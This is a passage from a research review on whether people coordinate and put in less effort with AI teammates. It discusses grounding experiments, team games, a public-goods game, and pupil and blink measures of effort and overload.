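If the yaw pilot calls out "slower", the thrust pilot has to work out whether that means now or after the next ring, and the yaw pilot has to find out whether the message got through. Psychologists call this process grounding. Common ground is the knowledge that partners know they share. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarizes the standard account, by Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan. One partner presents something, and the other accepts it by giving a sign of understanding, such as an "okay" or a relevant reply. If the sign is missing or looks wrong, they repair the misunderstanding by asking or rephrasing.

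Partners stop clarifying once they understand each other well enough for their purpose. This level of understanding is called the grounding criterion. An air traffic controller needs perfect accuracy, while two people chatting in a checkout line need very little. Partners also try to keep their combined effort low, which is called the principle of least collaborative effort. For example, it often takes less effort overall to say "the dark one" and let the other person ask which one than to compose a perfect description.

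Harder tasks usually need more grounding. When the ring is small, partners have to agree more closely on what "slower" means, so the criterion for grounding is stricter. Partners also have more to explain when they can't see the same things, as with the spacecraft pilots, who each look out of a different window. Poelitz and colleagues describe experiments by Robert Kraut and others in which pairs who lost some of their shared view of the work talked more and took longer.

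But a hard task also makes talking more of a burden, because it leaves less time and attention for conversation. A question is worth asking if the chance of a misunderstanding, times the chance that asking clears it up, times the damage the misunderstanding would do, exceeds the burden of asking. In the made-up example below, a misunderstanding always does 10 units of damage. Asking clears up 90% of misunderstandings with a human partner and 60% with an AI.

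| Task and partner | Value of asking | Cost of asking | Worth it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, human | 0.2 × 0.9 × 10 = 1.8 | 1 | Yes |
| Easy, AI | 0.2 × 0.6 × 10 = 1.2 | 1 | Yes |
| Hard, human | 0.4 × 0.9 × 10 = 3.6 | 3 | Yes |
| Hard, AI | 0.4 × 0.6 × 10 = 2.4 | 3 | No |

In this example, people stop asking only when the partner is an AI and the task is hard. If the cost of asking had risen to 2 instead of 3, they would have kept asking the AI too. So the view predicts that a gap in communication grows with difficulty only if difficulty raises the cost of talking faster than the need for it, and if the AI is worse than a person at clearing things up, or people believe it is.

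### Twelve baskets

There is good evidence that at least some AI systems are poor at this. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, used a matching task based on one that Clark and Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs published in 1986. A "director" sees pictures of twelve baskets in a set order and describes them in a typed chat. A "matcher", who has the same pictures plus a few extras, tries to put the twelve in that order. They play four rounds with the same baskets, in a new order each time.

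The baskets have no obvious names, so partners have to invent them. One human pair considered several descriptions of a basket and settled on "scary rodent" by the third round. After that, they needed only a couple of words.

The researchers compared 32 human pairs with 39 mixed pairs, in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played one of the roles. Participants knew their partner might be a person or an AI but did not know which. The table shows the average change from one round to the next.

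| Director and matcher | Baskets matched correctly | Words | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | +4.0 points | −75 | −4.1 |
| Person directing AI | −1.1 points (not significant) | −129 (not significant) | −5.7 |
| AI directing person | −15.3 points | −25 (not significant) | +0.2 (not significant) |

Only the human pairs reliably became both briefer and more accurate. When people directed an AI, their number of turns fell significantly. Their estimated drop in words was larger than that of the human pairs, but too uncertain to rule out chance. They also started from a much higher level, using more words and turns than any other kind of pair. They seem to have been economizing as best they could with a partner that kept asking for confirmation.

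When the AI directed, some human matchers asked clarifying questions at first, then appeared to realize that their partner was not a capable communicator and gave up. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to the behavior the view describes. However, Zeng and colleagues saw it in the transcripts and did not count how often it happened.

One of their examples shows why someone might give up. In the second round, a matcher asked four questions about one basket, including whether the band had a zigzag pattern, and got it right. In the fourth round, the AI described a basket the matcher had already placed. The matcher pointed this out, and the AI replied that the placement was correct, which caused another error.

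The collapse in accuracy doesn't itself show that people stopped trying, because the AI directors sometimes described the wrong basket or lost track of the order, and the matcher couldn't fix that by trying harder. The researchers had also set GPT-5.2 not to reason before answering, so that it would reply quickly. When they let two copies of it reason more, accuracy in the fourth round was 92% or 100%, compared with 77% without reasoning. They ran each of these versions only once or twice, but the difficulty of coordinating with an AI, which the view depends on, may well shrink as models improve.

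Zeng and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cameron Jones and others in which partners took turns describing abstract shapes for 50 rounds and could not discuss them. Human pairs and AI pairs both improved, but mixed pairs did poorly, even when the researchers prompted the AI to write short, humanlike descriptions. Because no one could ask questions, people giving up on asking them cannot explain the poor results, so mixed pairs can evidently fail to build common ground without anyone withdrawing effort.

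The benchmark by Poelitz and colleagues, a standard test of common ground, has a person and an AI solve a puzzle together. They have to refer to pieces, act jointly and repair misunderstandings, and the researchers vary how much the partners know about the puzzle's current state. With GPT-4.1 as the partner, the task reproduced established findings from human pairs but also showed clear differences.

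They also cite a 2016 study by Kevin Corti and Alex Gillespie, in which people were less likely to repair misunderstandings if they believed their partner was an AI. In the spacecraft experiment, a competent human played the AI, but people may have skipped questions because they expected useless answers, and so never found out that the answers would have been good.

### A robot that misunderstands

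In *Grounding and Communication Effort in Human-Robot Collaboration* (November 2026), Zhang, Knibbe and colleagues deliberately caused misunderstandings between people and a robot. Each of 32 people worked across a table from Tiago, a robot with an arm, stocking a pretend grocery shelf and preparing a pretend injection for a critically ill patient. For half of them, the robot misread requests in plausible ways, such as taking "Can you …?" as a question about its abilities. The researchers also varied whether the robot confirmed what it had understood before acting.

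People whose robot misread them felt they had much less common ground with it and reported putting more effort into communicating. Their odds of giving a higher effort rating were about 50 times greater, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to about 1,200, so the estimate is too imprecise to show much more than the direction of the difference.

Interviews suggest that people put their effort into planning their wording and watching the robot for signs that it had understood. "You can't make assumptions that it will just understand," one said. Some repeatedly rebuilt common ground, while others never achieved it and finished the task by working around the problem.

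The study had no human partner for comparison, so it can't show that coordinating with a robot takes more effort than coordinating with a person. It also suggests a limit to the view, since people can turn to their own part of a task only if they can do it without their partner's help. These participants made the effort to communicate because only the robot could reach the objects they needed.

The injection task was meant to feel more serious than the grocery task, so the two differ in stakes rather than difficulty. In the interviews, people tended to find the robot's confirmations worthwhile when a mistake would be serious. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which a question is more valuable when a misunderstanding would do more damage. Zhang and colleagues also report that people's ratings showed slightly more effort on the serious task, but the standard error of 0.002 is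 implausibly small for 64 ratings on a five-point scale. The statistical model probably did not fit properly.

So people should talk more to an AI when a task gets harder because mistakes have worse consequences, and less when it gets harder because time is short. The small rings in the spacecraft experiment made the task somewhat harder in both ways.

### More messages, not fewer

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2026) found that people talked more to an AI partner than to a human one, which contradicts the simplest version of the view, that people talk less to an AI. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to make advertisements for a think tank's annual report with either another person or an AI agent based on GPT-4o. The partners shared a screen and a chat window for 40 minutes. The agent could write and edit text, choose or generate images and send messages, but not submit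 the finished ads. Participants were not told until afterwards whether their partner was an AI, though nearly all of those who had one guessed.

| Measure, per person | With an AI agent, compared with a human partner |
|---|---|
| Messages sent | 56% more |
| Share of messages about the task | 9 percentage points higher |
| Share of interpersonal messages | 11 percentage points lower |
| Direct edits to the text | 73% fewer |
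| Share of text work done by the partner | 58%, compared with 50% |
| Ads submitted | 50% more |

Task messages included suggestions, instructions and planning. Interpersonal messages built rapport or expressed feelings, such as an apology for going to get coffee. We would expect the shift toward task messages if people treat an AI as something to direct rather than someone to get along with. Still, the number of interpersonal messages probably didn't fall. Their share was about a fifth smaller, but the total number of messages was 56% larger, which works out to roughly 25% more interpersonal messages.

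Ju and Aral's figure of 50 percent more ads is per person. Someone with an AI submitted about six ads and someone with a human partner about four, so a human pair submitted about eight together, more than one person with an AI did. Nobody in the experiment worked alone, so it can't show how much either kind of partner added. Raters judged the text of the ads made with AI to be better and the images worse.

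Coordinating with an AI could take a lot of effort even though people write more to an AI. In this task, messages were a way of getting work done. A person who writes "make the headline shorter" doesn't have to edit the headline. Difficult coordination can also lead to more messages. If each request takes three attempts instead of one, people who persist will send more messages, and only those who give up will send fewer. The people who directed an AI in the basket experiment also used a lot of words.

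Both answers are reasonable, but they make the view harder to test because it can then explain more talk as well as less. Its proponents need to say in advance which they expect. More talk seems likely where the AI can do the person's work on request, and less where talking is optional and time is short. The spacecraft task is the second kind. A steering pilot could ask Alice to slow down but could not hand over the steering.

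The advertising experiment also provides some evidence that coordinating with an AI helps. Among people with an AI partner, those who sent a higher share of task messages made ads that raters scored higher for both text and images. The benefit for the number of ads was negligible. The coefficients imply that someone who sent only task messages made about half an ad more than someone who sent none. People chose how to write to their partner, so these differences may arise because more able or more careful people wrote differently.

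People who recognized that their partner was an AI sent about 16 more messages than the few who took it for a person. This fits poorly with the idea that people communicate less when they know their partner is a machine. But the causation may be reversed, because sending more messages also helps people work out what they are talking to.

### Coordination without words

Counting messages misses a lot of coordination. In the console cooking game, teams with an AI collided more often, and those collisions had little to do with conversation. The University of Newcastle's *The best team player* (2023) describes a game like Pong in which two players moved paddles along the bottom of a screen to deflect falling balls. Human pairs did better than pairs with an equally skilled machine, even though partners could not communicate at all.

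Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023), in *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, compared 63 human pairs with 288 people who each had a machine partner. Their measure accounts for how well each player does alone. If one player misses 30% of balls and the other 40%, and neither affects the other, together they should miss 12% (0.3 × 0.4). If they actually miss 20%, they have done 8 percentage points worse than expected. Both kinds of team fell short in this way. The shortfall was smaller when human pairs collaborated than when they competed, but collaborating reduced it less with a machine partner.

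A companion analysis, *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams* (Hedley, Bennett and colleagues, 2023), suggests why. Human pairs kept their paddles further apart when collaborating than when competing, by 12% of the screen's width, so that each covered an area. With a machine partner, the difference was only 3%. Human pairs also moved in step less often, which helps in this game because two paddles in the same place catch no more than one paddle would.

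With one ball per player, human pairs and teams with a machine moved in step about equally often. With three, six or nine balls per player, the teams with a machine did so more often. Hedley and colleagues tested directly whether this difference depended on the number of balls, and found that it did. That makes their study better evidence than the spacecraft experiment that a gap in coordination can change as a task gets harder.

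However, it doesn't show that the people stopped coordinating, because half of the movement came from the machine. One version of the machine was trained with rewards for hits, and the others calculated where and when the balls would arrive. Any of them may have gone after balls that the person was already covering. The people with machine partners were also seven years older on average, though comparing each team with its own members' solo scores should remove some of that effect.

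Dividing up the screen works only if each player can guess what the other will do. In their companion study of all-human spacecraft teams, Qin and colleagues measured a similar kind of predictability by training a neural network to predict what one pilot would do in the next half second. The network used the craft's path and one second of data on the other two pilots, including their pupils, brain waves and control actions. Teams whose members were easier to predict this way passed more rings (P < 0.001).

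If people can't predict an AI partner, they might have good reason to watch it less and concentrate on their own controls. But the link between predictability and smooth flying is a correlation across just ten teams, and smooth flying may be what makes pilots predictable. Predictability also stayed about the same over the three sessions while teams passed more rings, so it can't explain their improvement. Alice's player had practiced behaving consistently, which should have made Alice unusually predictable, though a consistent partner can still puzzle two beginners. Qin and colleagues did not report predictability for teams with Alice.

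Evidence from other tasks is consistent with the ball game results. *AI-teaming*, a research review by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues (2024), generally finds that adding an AI teammate often reduces coordination and communication. In experiments by Mustafa Demir and others, three-member teams operated a simulated drone. Teams that included an AI volunteered and requested less information, and they performed worse. Schmutz and colleagues emphasize that only a few studies have examined such processes and that it remains unclear why the communication problems occur.

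### Asking colleagues for help

An AI might also change how people coordinate with each other. That possibility matters for the spacecraft teams because each volunteer who flew with Alice also had a human teammate to talk to.

In November 2026, Chow, Deng and colleagues asked 248 office workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI (*AI-Induced Social Erosion*, 2026). After each scenario, the workers rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback. Ratings were 0.24 points lower on a five-point scale when the scenario involved AI. The drop was largest for brainstorming (0.41) and also significant for checking a piece of work (0.26). The drops for seeking reassurance and looking up information were smaller and could have been due to chance.

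This is a modest change in what people say they would do, and the effort of establishing common ground with the AI probably doesn't explain it. Participants said they would need less help because the AI had already given them enough. If so, they would ask fewer questions because they already had what they needed, not because asking wasn't worth the effort.

Another result fits this view better. People were more willing to ask a colleague for help (by 0.31 points) if they had used the AI in a workspace that the colleague could see. One participant liked being able to ask "without me having to explain it from scratch." The shared record gave both people common ground in advance, which made asking easier. Some also felt less awkward about asking once the colleague could see that they had tried, but that reason is social and separate from the effort of reaching understanding.

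### What would count against the view

If people stop coordinating with an AI because it takes too much effort, they should start again when it gets easier. A short list of commands that the AI reliably obeys would make it easier, and so would a display that shows both partners the same thing. If people still coordinated less than they do with a person, and the team still fell behind, effort would be a poor explanation. Results from the spacecraft experiment already hint at this. Saying a command word such as "slower" takes about as little effort as talking can, yet the gap between the teams was as clear in trials with command words as in those with free speech.

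Two other results would count against the view. When a task gets harder, people might ask an AI as many clarifying questions as they ask a person. Or they might talk less with the AI and also put less effort into their own part, which would look more like disengagement.

This view can't explain some results. In the experiment with colored squares, people produced slightly less with a robot in their group, even though each worker had a separate color and almost nothing to coordinate. The effort of coordinating is therefore at most one of several reasons why people work differently with machines.

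Other evidence fits the view. Schmutz and colleagues cite a study in which coordination training improved the performance of human-AI teams, especially weak ones. The view predicts this, but almost any team might benefit from such training. The view would have stronger support if the training helped teams with an AI more than all-human teams, and if that difference was largest on the hardest version of the task.

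## The view that calling a partner an AI changes little or raises effort

On the skeptical view, people respond to what a partner does, and believing that it is an AI changes little by itself. In most of the experiments that found a gap between human and AI partners, the partner also behaved differently, as when the AI in the console game got in people's way. If the skeptical view is right, there is less need for loafing, lost social incentives or the effort of coordination to explain why people might do worse with an AI partner. A stronger version of this view is that the belief can make people work *harder*, particularly on difficult tasks.

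Several team experiments fit the cautious version of this view. Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *Would you trust an AI team member?*, studied trust in teams with a human or an AI member. PsyPost's *Trust in human vs AI teammates depends on team size study finds* describes what appear to be the same experiments, one with pairs and one with 318 people in teams of three. Objective performance did not differ between teams with a human member and teams with an AI member in either experiment. In pairs, people who played a software developer trusted a human teammate more, but in teams of three there was no difference in trust.

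*How voice and helpfulness shape perceptions in human–agent teams* found that team performance depended on how helpful a voice assistant was, but found no detectable effect of how human it sounded. Every participant had an artificial teammate, so the experiment can't show what happens when people believe their teammate is human. Calling a partner an AI can also raise expectations. In *AI Agents as Team Members*, Dennis, Lakhiwal and Sachdeva (2023) found that people credited AI members with more ability and integrity than human members.

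### Escaping from an island

In *Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition*, Schelble, Flathmann and colleagues (2023) varied what people believed about a teammate and how hard the task was. This is the closest test so far of whether the label matters more on harder tasks. People who believed a teammate was an AI did worse overall but significantly better on the hardest version, nearly the reverse of the spacecraft result.

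*A Critique of Human-Autonomous Team Dynamics* (Shi, 2023) describes the methods and reproduces the averages. Three players have to escape from an island where different kinds of terrain take different abilities to cross. They can't talk or type to one another, so they have to work out each other's plans from their moves. Of the 30 teams, 15 had three students. The other 15 had two students and a hidden person who posed as an AI and tried to play like a typical human. Teams played 15 rounds on easy, medium and hard maps.

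The deception probably worked. *What Happens When Humans Believe Their Teammate is an AI?* (Musick, O'Neill and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 46 teams that had played the same game. According to Shi, only four people doubted that their teammate was an AI.

| Map | Average score, all-human teams | Average score, teams with a supposed AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 106.3 | 110.9 | +4% |
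| Medium | 118.8 | 124.4 | +5% |
| Hard | 133.0 | 127.8 | −4% |
| All maps | 357.7 | 362.9 | +1% |

The scores average the students' actions and leave out the hidden person's. Shi inconsistently treats the higher total as better but the lower score on each map as better. Lower scores are almost certainly better, since the scores rise with difficulty and people should need more moves on harder maps. The figures then match what Schelble and colleagues concluded. If higher scores were better, the figures would contradict that conclusion, both overall and on the hard maps.

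Differences of 4 or 5% are very large compared with the variation between teams. Going by the standard deviations in Shi's table, students with the supposed AI did 2.4 standard deviations worse on easy maps, 1.7 worse on medium maps and 1.9 better on hard ones. These differences are roughly four to five times the average loafing effect, which is a lot to expect from changing how the partner is described.

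The table may list standard errors, which in groups of 15 are about a quarter the size of standard deviations. The gaps would then be a more ordinary 0.4 to 0.6 standard deviations, and none would be significant alone. But the reversal from doing worse on easy maps to doing better on hard ones would still be about twice its standard error, assuming a team's scores on different maps are unrelated. The reversal is therefore better supported than the gap on any one kind of map.

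### Better scores without more effort

The island experiment varied more than the partner's label. The third player in the all-human teams was another student, while the hidden person presumably knew the game well. A practiced partner would help most on hard maps, so the partner's skill could explain the advantage there even if the students' beliefs about the partner had no effect. Skill can't easily explain why the students did worse with this partner on the easier maps.

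A better score on hard maps also doesn't show that anyone tried harder. Fewer moves could mean that students planned more carefully, which would fit social compensation if they expected the AI to struggle. But fewer moves could also mean that they held back and let the AI lead. Because the score leaves out the hidden person's moves, any work that students left to the "AI" would lower their own average and make them look more efficient. The need for different abilities limits how much anyone could leave to a teammate, but probably doesn't remove the problem.

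There was little sign that students with a supposed AI teammate failed to build common ground. Schelble and colleagues asked students in both kinds of team how features of the task and the teamwork were related, then scored the similarity of teammates' answers from 0 to 1. For teamwork, the average was 0.31 in all-human teams and 0.26 in teams with the supposed AI. For the task, the averages were 0.50 and 0.52, respectively. With 15 teams in each group, chance could easily produce either difference.

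### Why the spacecraft result went the other way

In the spacecraft experiment, Qin and colleagues found no clear gap on easy rings and a significant disadvantage with Alice on harder ones. Teams with Alice also did worse in silent trials, so the ban on talking in the island game can't alone explain the reversal between the two experiments.

How people reached the hard level is a more promising explanation. All the island teams had a score for the hard maps, but spacecraft teams had to pass the larger rings before reaching the hard ones, and that requirement can make a small disadvantage grow.

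The hidden players also had different instructions. The one on the island tried to play like a typical person, whereas Alice's player was an expert who had trained to be consistent. A typical person may wait for a confused teammate or take the more obvious route. If people care mainly about how a partner behaves, as the skeptic thinks, this difference might matter a lot.

Practice might matter too. Shi calls the difficulty levels "stages", which may mean the hard maps came last. If so, students had already spent ten rounds getting used to the supposed AI. In the console game, the initial loss from adding an AI had disappeared by the sixth round. Practice would explain why a disadvantage faded, but not why it became an advantage. The smallest spacecraft rings also came last, but only within each flight. Across sessions, the gap between the spacecraft teams became clearer instead of fading.

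Finally, the two experiments score different things. The island score counts actions, and fewer is better, whereas spacecraft pilots got no credit for doing less. In both experiments, people with an "AI" were busier when the task was easy. Pilots pressed the trackpad more with Alice, but the difference shrank on the hard rings. Students with the supposed AI made more moves on easy and medium island maps and fewer on hard ones.

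This similarity may be a coincidence, since steering corrections and moves across a map have little in common. But it is a reason not to treat the two results as simply opposite findings about effort. The island result does challenge the idea that believing a teammate is an AI generally hurts performance more as tasks get harder.

### A hundred tokens a round

An economic game isolates the effect of the label much better. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, placed people in groups of three with a fourth player that was always a simple computer program. They told some groups that this player was a human and others that it was an AI. The program either gave everything, gave nothing or matched the group's average from the previous round.

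In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four players. Each token in the pot was worth 1.5 tokens to the group but only 0.375 to the player who contributed it, which gave players a reason to hold back. People who share the credit for pooled work face the same temptation.

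The AI label made no detectable difference among the 236 people in the analysis (P = 0.74). Such a result may only mean that the experiment was too small, so Mutzner and colleagues ran a further test, which ruled out a difference of more than five tokens in either direction. The estimated effect of the label was 0.4 fewer tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. They had not registered this test in advance.

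The evidence for equivalence is good but a little weaker than it looks. A typical contribution was about 41 tokens, so five tokens is 12% of that. The analysis treats players as independent, although three people shared each pot and reacted to its size. It also appears to hold constant what everyone gave in the previous round. People who gave one token less in one round tended to give 0.28 less in the next, so a lasting effect of the label would build up to at least 1.4 times the estimate. The lower end of the interval would then be slightly beyond five tokens.

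A more important limit is that after each round, people learned the group's total and their own earnings, but not who had given what. Someone in a group with an "AI" could not tell whether it had given 100 tokens or none. People gave about as much alongside the program that gave everything as alongside the one that gave nothing. If a player's actual generosity had so little influence, we shouldn't expect its label to have much. Mutzner and colleagues describe the equivalence as "bounded" by this anonymous, aggregate feedback.

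Many real settings are like this, including large online communities, but a spacecraft is not, because the pilots steering it can tell at once whether it is flying too fast. When people can trace a failure to the AI, they may become angry with it, make allowances for it or stop relying on it, none of which was possible in the token game.

The human majority may also have mattered. Mutzner and colleagues cite an experiment by Kinga Makovi and others in which people cooperated less when they believed that *all* their partners were machines. Interviews by Musick and colleagues suggest something similar. According to Shi's summary, teams with two supposed AIs tended to concentrate on single tasks and communicate very little, while teams with two acknowledged humans and one supposed AI still coordinated through their movements. But the spacecraft teams also had a human majority, so if the label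 did cause their gap, having another person on the team wasn't enough to prevent it.

Giving up tokens is also a choice about money. It takes no skill or stamina and doesn't get harder, so the game measures people's willingness to contribute, not how they cope with a demanding task.

### Who takes the blame

Research on responsibility gives some support to the bolder claim that an AI partner can raise effort. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* reports four studies. In the first, on bank lending, people took more responsibility for an error when their imagined teammate was an AI. The gap was 7 points out of 100 in that study and roughly 9 to 14 points in the others. It appeared whether people imagined themselves in the team or judged someone called Jo, and whether the error was serious, such as falsifying a client's finances, or just a wrong file number.

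People seem to reason that an AI has less freedom to decide. In the second study, they rated the human as having more autonomy than the AI, and this statistically accounted for a bit under half of the difference in responsibility. Their beliefs about how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the effect.

The studies did not measure effort. All 1,801 people read about an error that had already happened and said who was responsible. Nobody processed a loan, and according to the paper, the studies measured stated responsibility, not behavior. A person who expects to be blamed for a bad loan might still put in more effort, since they have more reason to reread the application.

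The rating scale is also a problem. It ran from the human to the teammate, so any responsibility that people didn't give the AI went to the human. Someone who thinks software can't be responsible for anything would move the slider toward the human without feeling any more responsible. They might blame the bank or the software company, but the scale didn't include either. In the first study, the average with an AI was still slightly below 50, so on average people didn't take most of the responsibility.

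Feeling responsible doesn't guarantee careful work, either. The students who checked circuit boards after the robot said they felt as responsible as those working alone, but they missed more defects.

### Opposite reactions can cancel out

People in the responsibility studies disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. When the teammate was human, most people in the second study split responsibility for the serious error fairly evenly, and the standard deviation was 10.8 points. The standard deviation was 22.7 points when the teammate was an AI, evidently because some people assigned nearly all the responsibility to the human while others assigned a large share to the AI.

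Calling a partner an AI could strongly affect many people's effort without changing the average. People who expect an AI to fail might check all of its work, while those who expect it to succeed might check almost none. A harder task could widen this gap and still leave the average unchanged. Experiments that compare only group averages would miss this, so researchers should at least report whether effort varies more with an AI partner.

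The experiment with colored squares is also evidence against the strict claim that only behavior matters, because people produced about 2% less even though the robot in their group performed like an average person. The token game could easily have missed an effect that small. The two results are compatible if the label usually changes people's contributions by a few percent, but then it would explain little of the large gap between the spacecraft teams.

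## How to tell loafing from overload and coordination trouble

All the explanations so far can account for a team doing worse with an AI partner once the task gets hard, but they differ in what else should happen. The table compares people with an AI partner to people with an equally capable human partner, on a task that is hard but possible.

| Explanation | Effort on own part | Communication | Attention | Self-rated effort | If individual contributions become visible |
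|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social loafing | Lower, if people expect the AI to cope | Lower | Lower for the whole task | Lower, or unchanged if people don't notice | Effort recovers |
| Lost social incentives | Lower | Lower | Lower for the whole task | Lower | Effort recovers if another person can see them |
| Costly coordination | Same or higher | Lower where talking is optional | Shifts from the partner to one's own part | Same or higher | Little change |
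| Overload | High, with more mistakes | Lower and later | Narrows to whatever is most urgent | Higher | No improvement, perhaps more mistakes |
| Giving up | Much lower | Much lower | Wanders | Low engagement, though the task may feel exhausting | Little change while success seems impossible |
| The label makes no difference | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same change with both partners |

Communication falls in five of the six rows, so a drop in communication doesn't help much to tell the explanations apart. Making each person's contribution visible is a better test. Social loafing depends on contributions being pooled, so people who are loafing should try harder once their own share can be seen. Being observed doesn't give overloaded people more capacity, and it may make them tense.

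Researchers could also vary who sees the scores. If a computer records each person's share and pays them for it, loafing should shrink even if no human sees the scores. But if people loaf because they lack social reasons to work, their effort should recover only when a human sees the scores.

### Pupils

Pupils widen during mental work. The review *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* (van der Wel and van Steenbergen, 2018) finds that they usually widen further as a task gets harder. But a harder task demands more whether or not people try harder, so a difference in pupil size between easy and hard versions can't show by itself whether pupils respond to the demand or the effort.

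How pupils respond at the limit of people's capacity matters more here, because the pupils of people who flew with Alice stopped widening as the rings shrank. In *Pupillary responses index cognitive resource limitations*, Granholm, Asarnow and colleagues (1996) had 22 undergraduates remember strings of 5, 9 or 13 digits. According to van der Wel and van Steenbergen, pupils widened up to about nine digits and then shrank. When the decline starts probably depends on whether people are told to keep rehearsing, which suggests that the decline is partly voluntary.

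In *Pitch Discrimination in Musicians and Non-Musicians*, musicians' pupils widened as their accuracy fell from 96% to 65%, then shrank when accuracy fell further, which the researchers suggest was due to overload. Non-musicians' pupils did not respond to difficulty, perhaps because even the easiest sounds took nearly all of the listeners' capacity. The unchanged pupil size in the spacecraft experiment could have the same cause.

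Other hearing researchers attribute the same curve to motivation. According to *Spatial separation enhances speech intelligibility but increases listening effort*, pupils shrink because people lose motivation when further effort seems useless. *Impact of SNR, peripheral auditory sensitivity, and central cognitive profile* puts the turning point for most listeners at about 40 to 50% of speech understood and treats it as the point where they disengage. The curve alone can't show which explanation is right.

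Offering a reward can help distinguish loafing from overload. Kraus, Obleser and Herrmann (2023), in *Pupil Size Sensitivity to Listening Demand Depends on Motivational State*, asked 33 people to press a button when they heard a brief gap in a burst of noise. In the hard version, the gap was so short that each person caught about 65% of them, and in the easy version it was twice as long. Before each burst, people learned whether they could earn money on it. The prospect of money widened pupils most in the hard version, where it also improved performance. Those listeners evidently weren't trying as hard as they could when no money was offered. If a reward changes neither pupils nor performance, overload becomes more likely.

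Rewards don't always work this well. *Previous Mental Load and Incentives Influence Anticipatory Arousal* describes two similar studies that offered people 5 euros or 20 cents for understanding speech in noise. The larger sum clearly widened pupils in only one of the studies.

Pupil size also depends on how a task gets harder. *A Review of the Use of Gaze and Pupil Metrics* (Gorin, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment with Pong in which pupils widened steadily as the paddle shrank. When the game sped up instead, pupils were widest at medium speed. The spacecraft task combined smaller targets with a time limit, so it isn't obvious which pattern to expect.

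Movement can also widen pupils. In *Pupil dilation reflects effortful action invigoration in overcoming aversive Pavlovian biases*, pupil size depended most on whether people made a response at all. *Fidgeting Increases Pupil Diameter During Auditory Processing in Young Healthy Adults* reports that even fidgeting widens pupils. The extra trackpad presses with Alice could therefore be part of the reason the pilots' pupils were wider.

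Qin and colleagues also expressed pupil size as a percentage change from a baseline. Van der Wel and van Steenbergen warn that this can invalidate results, because the same widening is a larger percentage of a small pupil. They prefer subtracting the baseline. The flatter pattern with Alice also appears in standardized data, so this problem mainly affects the claim that pupils were larger overall.

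### Blinks

People blink less when they don't want to miss anything. Ranti, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Blink Rate Patterns Provide a Reliable Measure of Individual Engagement*, had 21 adults watch videos that switched between animals on land and under water. About half counted the land animals and the others counted the water animals. All 21 blinked less during the scenes that mattered for their count. By this measure, frequent blinking means low engagement.

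But hard thinking can make people blink more. *Mental workload and visual impairment* (Pérez, Nunes and colleagues, 2008) suggests that mental work raises blink rate while visual demand lowers it. Gorin and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which people blinked least while memorizing a picture and most while holding it in mind.

Steering through rings is mostly a visual job. Navia, Ibáñez-Gijón and colleagues (2025) found in *Eye-tracking metrics for estimating workload and characterizing errors in conflict detection* that 24 novices in simulated air traffic control blinked less and had wider pupils when they handled twelve aircraft instead of six. Charles and Nixon (2017), in *Blink counts can differentiate between task type and load*, also counted fewer blinks when people had more to look at. The pilots with Alice blinked more, which is some evidence against visual overload, but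 it doesn't distinguish a pilot who has lost interest from one who is busy wondering what Alice will do next.

*Attentional Modulation of Eye Blinking* reports that blinking also varied with age and sex in a study of 604 people, so small groups of different people are hard to compare. It would be safer to compare each person's blinks on easy and hard rings, then test whether that change differs between the groups.

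### Where people look and what they do

Researchers can learn more from gaze when they combine it with people's actions. Navia and colleagues examined two planned conflicts, in which aircraft would come too close unless the controller intervened. In the simpler one, people who succeeded looked at the two aircraft for an average of 36 seconds, while people who failed looked for 16 seconds and hardly intervened. In the other, with three aircraft, people who failed looked at least as long as those who succeeded (82 seconds against 69) but intervened a third as often.

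The researchers infer that people tended to overlook the simple conflict, but noticed the complex one and couldn't work out what to do. Someone who has given up should spend little time looking and do little, whereas an overloaded person may look for a long time and still do little.

Only 8 of the 24 people solved the conflict that was meant to be easy, while about half solved the difficult one. The easy conflict came 140 seconds into the 16-minute scenario and the difficult one came at 240 seconds in the same scenario, so some people may have missed the easy one because they were still getting an overview of the traffic.

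To tell whether people are focusing on their own part of a task, researchers need to measure how often those people look at their partner's part. Rheem's *Exploring Sharing of Task Representations Among Human-AI Teams Using Gaze Analysis* describes a suitable task. People hand a surgeon virtual tools in only two of four colors, while a robot hands over the other two colors, stands idle or is absent. People who treat the robot as a teammate should glance at its colors more often when it is working than when they work alone. If these glances became rarer on a harder task while people's own work stayed accurate, that would support the idea that they were focusing on their own part.

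But overload can narrow gaze too. In the air traffic simulation, people kept their eyes more on their own sector as the airspace became more complex. Gaze also can't show whether people took in what they saw. The measures of searching in the circuit-board experiment had the same limit.

Counts of control inputs show little more than whether people are still operating the controls. The timing and size of each correction would be more informative. Researchers could add an occasional strong gust to the spacecraft task and measure how quickly and accurately each pilot responds. A slow but accurate correction would suggest low effort, while a fast one that overshoots or goes the wrong way would suggest overload. An overloaded pilot may also be slow, so this test works best alongside gaze data.

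### Ratings and brain waves

When people rate their effort, they may mean how hard they tried or how hard the task felt. In *Physiological Predictors of Operator Performance*, Pütz, Mertens and colleagues (2024) had 50 people monitor a panel of 15 gauges for ten nine-minute blocks. As time passed, people felt less engaged and their pupils shrank, but the work felt more effortful. In the last two blocks, when they could earn a bonus for fast responses, they felt more engaged, their pupils widened and they responded faster, but the work felt less effortful. Someone who reports high effort may therefore have been trying less hard than someone who reports low effort.

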